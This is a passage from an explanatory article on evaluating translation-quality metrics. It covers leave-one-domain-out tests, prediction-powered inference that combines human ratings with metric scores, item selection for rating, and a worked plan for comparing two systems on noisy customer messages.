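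MSLC25, Knowles and colleagues' test of empty and mixed-language outputs, also includes English spelling variants. It produced some unexpected scores, though the paper describes several of these experiments as small-scale proofs of concept. Unlike the other three, SSA-MTE has human ratings of ordinary outputs from six translation systems. Most metrics had a Spearman correlation below 0.4 with those ratings, and correlations were around 0.1 for translation from Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. How much of this is due to the metrics depends on how well the raters agreed and how much the translations differed.

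Except for SSA-MTE, these sets show that a failure can happen but not how often. If one message in 10,000 drifts off topic, a metric that misses every such message may still be the best choice for comparing systems. The user has to estimate the frequency by reading a random sample of real outputs.

### Leaving out one domain in training

Developers of trained metrics can also withhold one domain's ratings from training and test on that domain. Suppose people have rated 10,000 translations in each of four domains: news, social media, e-commerce and customer conversations. The developer trains one copy of the metric on all 30,000 ratings from the first three domains, and a second copy on 7,500 ratings from each of the four, also 30,000 in total. Both copies then score the 2,500 translations of customer conversations that neither has trained on.

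The difference between the two copies' results estimates how much worse the metric performs when it is trained without ratings from the domain. Without the second copy, a poor result on conversations could mean only that conversations are hard to judge. Both copies should have the same amount of training data, since otherwise the copy trained on more domains would also have more ratings. As with the medical ratings, the test conversations should come from new systems and new raters. Repeating the procedure for each domain shows whether the drop in performance is general or specific to one of them.

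This design tests the effect of the ratings but not of the pretraining text, because both copies start from the same language model, which may have seen millions of conversations. It also applies only to trained metrics, and the four domains may resemble each other more than they resemble a hospital leaflet. A large loss would be a clear warning, and a small one would be encouraging.

### Combining a few ratings with many metric scores

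One hundred human ratings are too few to settle whether a metric is good, but a user may only need to know which of two systems is better. For that comparison, Gao and colleagues adapt a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to combine the ratings with metric scores. Their method stays correct even if the metric is poor.

People rate both systems' translations of L messages, and the metric scores those and another U messages that nobody rates. For each message, let d be the raters' score for system A minus their score for system B, and let f be the same difference in the metric's scores. The estimate of how much better A is than B is

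estimate = average d (rated) + λ × [average f (unrated) − average f (rated)]

where λ is a number that converts metric points into rating points and sets how much weight the metric gets. With λ = 0, only the ratings count.

The estimate is unbiased if the rated and unrated messages come from the same population. The average of f then has the same expected value in both groups, so the bracket has an expected value of zero, even after it is multiplied by any fixed λ. That leaves the average of d over randomly chosen messages, which is an unbiased estimate of A's advantage. A metric that always favours A by 0.1 adds 0.1 to both averages in the bracket, and the two cancel.

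The bracket reduces chance error. If the rated messages happen to suit A unusually well, the metric will usually show a larger advantage for A on them than on the rest, and the formula corrects for it. The best value of λ is the covariance of d and f divided by (1 + L/U) times the variance of f. With that value, the variance of the estimate is

variance = variance with ratings alone × [1 − r² × U / (L + U)]

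where r is the correlation between d and f. When there are many more unrated messages than rated ones, the saving approaches r², or 25% at r = 0.5.

Take 100 rated messages and 900 unrated ones. Raters put A ahead by 3.0 points out of 100 on average, and their differences have a spread of 20. The metric's differences have a spread of 0.10, with an average of 0.040 on the rated messages and 0.020 on the others. With r = 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 20 × 0.10 = 1.0, and λ is 1.0 / (1.11 × 0.01) = 90. The estimate becomes

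3.0 + 90 × (0.020 − 0.040) = 1.2 points

Judging by the metric's scores, the rated messages probably favored A more than the unrated ones did. The 95% confidence interval narrows from ±3.9 points to ±3.5, as it would if people had rated 129 messages instead of 100. Both intervals include a tie, so the user still can't say which system is better.

In practice the savings are usually smaller than 25%, because the formula uses the correlation between differences, which tends to be lower than a metric's ordinary correlation. Averaged over all metrics, Gao and colleagues found correlations of 0.17 to 0.25 for differences on six WMT datasets, against 0.27 to 0.43 for the scores of single systems. On five of these datasets the best metric saved 9 to 19% of the ratings, and on four of them BLEU saved about 1% or less. The saving may well be lower on unfamiliar text. But with a bad metric the user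 only loses that saving, whereas relying on metric scores alone can give a wrong answer that looks certain. When Gao and colleagues computed 95% intervals from GEMBA's scores alone, only about 30% of them contained the true difference, compared with about 95% for the combined method.

Very small samples need care because the user must estimate λ from the same few ratings. In simulations with 20 rated segments, the standard test gave false alarms 7 to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences many times, stayed close to 5%. It also helps to have people rate both systems on the same messages, because using different messages for each system increased the variance of the ratings-only estimate by 16 to 181% on average, depending on the dataset.

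Users are most likely to break the condition that rated and unrated texts come from the same population. Suppose the company had ratings only for news, where the metric scores A 0.04 higher, and combined them with scores for customer messages, where a quirk of the metric makes A score 0.01 higher. The bracket would shift the estimate by 90 × (0.01 − 0.04) = −2.7 points, and collecting more news ratings would not remove the error. Old ratings can cause the same problem if the messages have changed since. WMT's 2025 ratings can too, because the rated passages weren't a random sample.

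Users can also build a metric from a small set of ratings. Ryan and colleagues have a language model write new judging criteria, add suitable metrics from a collection of 48, and combine them by regression on fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback. With Qwen3 32B, the combined metric had a Kendall's tau of 0.382 on product descriptions, compared with 0.272 for an ordinary LLM judge. On travel plans with GPT-4o mini, however, its tau was −0.034, compared with 0.199 for the judge. A metric fitted to so few ratings needs to be tested on a separate set, which many users won't have.

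### Choosing which items to rate

Items for rating are usually chosen at random. Unell and colleagues propose a method for users who want to know how well an LLM judge agrees with people but can collect only 5 to 50 ratings.

1. The judge and several other language models score all the items, which is cheap.
2. A program computes the average agreement between the judge and the other models on the full set.
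3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size the user can afford, and keeps the one whose agreement between models is closest to that on the full set.
4. People rate the items in that subset, and the user computes the judge's agreement with them.

The method avoids subsets that are obviously unrepresentative. It reduced the error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% on average compared with random choice, in tests with five judges and 15 sets of ratings covering stories, summaries and medical text. It also needed 32.5% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy.

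Those are averages over many repetitions, but a user chooses items only once. The method beat random choice in only 53.8% of single trials. Its advantage was largest with the fewest ratings. With 50 ratings, it beat random choice in fewer than half of the single trials on two of the four measures of agreement.

Unell and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for a smaller typical error. They also assume that if the models agree with each other as much as usual on a subset, the judge also agrees with people as much as usual there. This assumption could fail on unfamiliar text, where all the models may misread the same dialect word. They did not test that case on any of the four datasets.

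The selected items aren't a random sample, so the user shouldn't put them into the prediction-powered formula, whose guarantee depends on random sampling. To favour certain items and keep the guarantee, the user can give them a higher, known chance of selection and then reduce their weight. If long messages are twice as likely to be chosen, each one counts half as much.

### A plan for customer messages

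Suppose a company translates Spanish customer messages into English for its support staff. The messages are full of typos and missing accents, and the company must choose between translation systems A and B. It has no reference translations, so it is considering CometKiwi and an LLM judge to evaluate the two systems.

The test starts with 2,050 messages drawn at random from the past three months, with personal details removed. A spelling checker measures the share of misspelt words in each message. Both systems translate every message, and both metrics score every translation.

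Next, the company writes its rating instructions. A translation is good if a support worker who reads it would do the right thing for the customer. Raters should not take points off when the translation corrects a typo in the Spanish. They should take off a few points for a typo in the English and many for a wrong amount, date or order number.

Two raters then score both systems' translations of 50 messages, which takes about four hours of work in all. This pilot shows how widely quality varies and how far the raters disagree. If their scores for the same translation differ by 30 points, the instructions need rewriting before anyone pays for more ratings.

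The pilot also supplies material for a paired test. The company takes the translations that both raters considered nearly perfect and makes two altered copies of each case. In one, a Spanish speaker corrects the typos in the source and leaves the translation alone, which should not affect the score. In the other, someone changes a fact in the translation, such as "I was charged twice" to "I was charged once", which should lower the score. A metric passes a case if the changed fact lowers the score by more than the corrected typos move it in either direction. Random scores would pass about a quarter of the time, so a metric that passes 40% of cases does better than chance but is hardly safe to use alone. The company keeps whichever metric passes more cases, so it doesn't have to use the main ratings to choose between them.

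For the main comparison, one rater scores both translations of 300 more messages, drawn at random from the remaining 2,000. At 77.8 seconds each, the 600 ratings take 13 hours. The other 1,700 messages have only metric scores. If the differences between the two translations' ratings have a spread of 20 points, the ratings alone would estimate A's advantage to within 2.3 points either way. If the metric's differences correlate with the rater's at 0.4, the prediction-powered estimate narrows this to 2.1 points. Reaching that precision with ratings alone would take 347 messages, so the metric saves about two hours of rating. If the correlation is 0.1, the metric saves only a few minutes, but the comparison is still valid.

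The company can also split the 300 messages at the median share of typos and compare the metric's correlation with human ratings in the two halves, using one system's translations. With 150 messages in each half, this test has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.5 to about 0.22, but would probably miss a fall to 0.4. Finding no difference can therefore rule out a drop about as large as BERTScore's under heavy noise, but not a moderate one.

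After choosing a system, the company may want to use the metric to detect declines in quality. Customers' messages will change with new products and slang, and the old ratings won't cover the new messages. Each month, the company can spend about two hours rating both systems on 50 new random messages, then recompute the estimate on current text.
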